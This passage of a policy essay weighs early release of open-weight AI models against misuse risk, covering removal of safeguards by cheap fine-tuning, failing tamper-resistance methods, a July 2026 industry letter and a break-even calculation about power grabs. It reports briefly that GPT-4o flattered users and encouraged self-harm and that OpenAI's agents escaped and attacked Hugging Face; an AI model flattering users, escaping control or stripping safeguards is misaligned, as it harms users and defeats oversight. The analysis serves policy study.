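The biology version was usually the best open model, but often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the competing models in the same way, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, OpenAI judged its own product against its own threshold. The result is also old for this field. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed AISI's network attack. That was a different test, but it shows how quickly open models improved at this kind of work.

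Few developers have published anything similar. In Transformer, Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. By then, people had released hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a standard, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every developer compares its model only with the best open model available, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. If each release raised misuse harm by 5%, ten releases would raise it by 63%. A programme of early releases for checking institutions would be prone to this problem, because each release would make the next one easier to justify.

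### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI couldn't have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month and could share their copies. Even if a website stops offering a model, people keep the copies they already have.

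The safeguards around a model offer little protection once people can download it. A hosting company can filter every request and answer and ban users, but someone who runs the model on his own computer can delete the filters. The model's own training to refuse remains, but an attacker can reverse it by training the model further on examples of the answers he wants. He can also use someone else's work, since a skilled person can publish a version with the safeguards already removed.

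Closed models share part of this weakness if their developers let customers retrain them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) bases its case against restriction on an experiment in which researchers broke a closed model's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own retraining service. Restricting open weights would not close that gap. But a company can inspect the training examples customers send, refuse them or shut down the service, and it can't do any of that after publishing the weights.

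Researchers have tried to build models that resist retraining. Inventors of these methods often report that they survive retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack these models, even the best methods fail within several hundred training steps, each a small update to the model's parameters. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

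A more promising approach is to keep dangerous text out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning dangerous biological abilities later as the usual post-training methods did. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has to be thorough, because when OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, Wallace and colleagues found no clear drop in the model's biology scores.

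Even after good filtering, someone can give the model a scientific paper containing the information it never learned, and the model may use it well. Casper and colleagues also point out that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that resists that much retraining may still not stop a determined attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of all these methods as a key gap in the evidence.

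Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model works best when checking institutions don't need that knowledge. A court or a newspaper doesn't need a model that knows how to grow viruses, so a developer could remove that knowledge before an early release without making the model worse at reading contracts. Hacking is harder to filter out, because a parliament defending its network needs much of the same knowledge as a criminal attacking it.

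### The July 2026 letter and the replies to it

The debate over open weights became a public campaign in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to matching the leading American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of stealing American research. Microsoft led an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison counts 235 companies among the signatories and notes that OpenAI joined late.

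The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

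The argument about defenders is strongest in hacking, where a company can fix its own software as soon as it finds a flaw. Hugging Face, for example, used open models against OpenAI's escaped agents. The argument is weaker in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to make than a software patch. It also shows only that defenders need the models, which restricted access could provide at less risk. A rule that waits for demonstrated harm makes sense for products that a company can recall, but open weights can't be recalled.

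Anthropic did not sign. Amodei, who doesn't want a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said protectionist bans "would not address my most serious national security concerns", as quoted by Quartz. He objects to dangerous models that their developers can't revoke or update. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that such models run on, answered that open models can be misused but that "those risks are not unique to open systems", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia is right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models, but OpenAI could retrain those models or shut them down.

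Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many signatories profit from cheap open ones. They agree about most models but disagree about those with dangerous capabilities, and the near-frontier models that would help checking institutions most are the most likely to have those capabilities. Alexander complains that neither side dealt with this directly. He writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that the letter didn't address it.

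*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, had made a more careful case for openness a year earlier. It argued that restrictions should need confident evidence, because a large but speculative risk shouldn't outweigh proven benefits. It added that model developers are not the only safeguard, since banks can block payments and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. The commentary also warned that keeping open models behind the frontier would create a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rents capable AI from a few companies. It would accept mandatory outside testing before release, as long as openness stayed the default.

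Part of that case, the claim that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage, was reasonable in August 2025 but is hard to defend after the hacking results of 2026. The case also demands confident evidence of misuse, but nobody has confident evidence about the chance of an AI-enabled power grab either. Someone who dismisses misuse as speculative would also have to dismiss one of the main reasons for releasing models early.

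Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, think that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake. Under their tiered system, most models could stay open, while credentialed researchers could download the most capable ones under rules like those for sensitive medical databases. Other researchers could work with a model in a closed test environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues also worry that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models.

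A tiered system restrains only the developers who follow it. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for helping people build weapons, while DeepSeek freely published a model that scored higher on general tests. A developer that holds back prevents only a few months of harm if another will publish anyway. The system also depends on showing that a model is safe, which is hard while attackers keep defeating the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues concede that some models might never qualify for any open tier, leaving most of the world without them.

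Alexander would wait for a first small disaster to make governments act, in biological terrorism as well as hacking. The median biological attack on the list he consulted killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he expects one attack of the less deadly kind to be enough for governments to ban everything. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and still fail.

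The strongest objection, as Alexander acknowledges, is that AI may improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack between the time it makes attacks twice as deadly and the time it makes them a thousand times as deadly. That increase takes about nine doublings. If each takes four months and attempts happen on average every five years, there is about a 45% chance of at least one attempt in those three years. With a doubling every month, the chance falls to about 14%. The attempt rate is invented, and Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would raise both figures. He also thinks that hacking alone would get people's attention.

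A ban after the first disaster would stop later, more dangerous models, but it would also leave every already published model in circulation. So Alexander's plan limits the damage only if governments react before developers publish a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### Open models could help small plots

Someone who wants to make power grabs harder has a special reason to hesitate over early release. People trying to seize power have usually needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk, and capable AI reduces the number they need. An open model would offer this help to plotters who couldn't get it from a closed one, and no company would see their questions or keep records that a court could later demand.

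AI that replaces staff could make a plot much easier to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plot has a 3% chance of exposing it. A plot with 50 members would stay secret 22% of the time. If AI did the work of 40 of them, it would stay secret 74% of the time. Such a tool can therefore help a conspiracy more than its test scores suggest.

How much an early release helps plotters depends on who they are. The head of a leading AI company or a president with privileged access already has a better model and gains nothing from the release. It helps slightly less powerful people, such as ambitious officers or a rich businessman. Tse and colleagues argue that well-resourced actors are the main danger because running and retraining the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill. That makes ordinary criminals less of a concern, but anyone in a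 position to seize a state is likely to be well resourced.

Early release still seems more likely to help the institutions than the plotters with reading, investigation and legal argument. Many people can use those abilities to expose a plot, but the abilities don't remove the plotters' need for people who will obey them. The balance is worse for hacking, because a small group could use a published hacking model against an army's autonomous weapons before the army had fixed their vulnerabilities, and the release would then cause the power grab it was meant to prevent.

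### A break-even calculation

Early release pays if

chance of a power grab in the months gained × reduction in its chance of success × loss if it succeeds

is greater than

extra misuse harm per month × months gained.

Suppose early release gives the institutions a model four months sooner, and there is a 0.2% chance that someone attempts a power grab in those months. If having the model cuts the attempt's chance of success by ten percentage points, say from 50% to 40%, the expected benefit is 0.2% × 10% = 0.02% of the loss from a successful power grab, or 0.005% a month. Early release is worthwhile if it adds less misuse harm than that each month.

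If a country produces $30 trillion a year and a successful usurper would cost it a fifth of that each year for 20 years, the loss is $120 trillion. Multiplying that by 0.005% gives $6 billion. Changing one input at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Break-even misuse harm per month, as a share of the loss | In money |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.005% | $6 billion |
| The model cuts the chance of success by only one percentage point | 0.0005% | $600 million |
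| The chance of an attempt is 2% | 0.05% | $60 billion |
| The release also adds a 0.01% chance of a successful grab by a small plot | 0.0025% | $3 billion |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. Past coups are weak evidence of how likely an AI-enabled attempt is, no institution has yet used AI to stop one, and the misuse studies measure abilities rather than damage. The money figure also leaves out the value of freedom and of lives, which many people would consider the larger part of the loss.

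The ten-point reduction in the starting case is probably generous. In the earlier example, an institution that takes six months to field a model waits 13 months in total. Publishing the model on the day customers get it would remove the four-month open-weight lag and cut the wait to nine months. This would determine whether the model arrives in time only for power grabs that take between nine and 13 months. The model would still arrive too late for faster ones, and it would have arrived in time for slower ones anyway. Earlier release would also give institutions facing a slower power grab four more months to use the model, and it might deter some plotters, but these gains are harder to estimate.

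The comparison must also count harms and benefits to the same people. Misuse harms people in every country, so a government that counts only the protection of its own democracy would release models too readily. But open weights would also protect other countries' institutions, and leaving out that benefit makes release look worse than it is.

Rare catastrophes could determine whether early release is worthwhile. If a release made a pandemic costing $20 trillion more likely by 0.03 percentage points a month, that would cancel the $6 billion benefit. With the one-point reduction, 0.003 points would be enough. No trial of 153 people could detect a change that small, and hacking losses would add to the harm. A developer that wants to publish early therefore has good reason to filter out dangerous biology before training.
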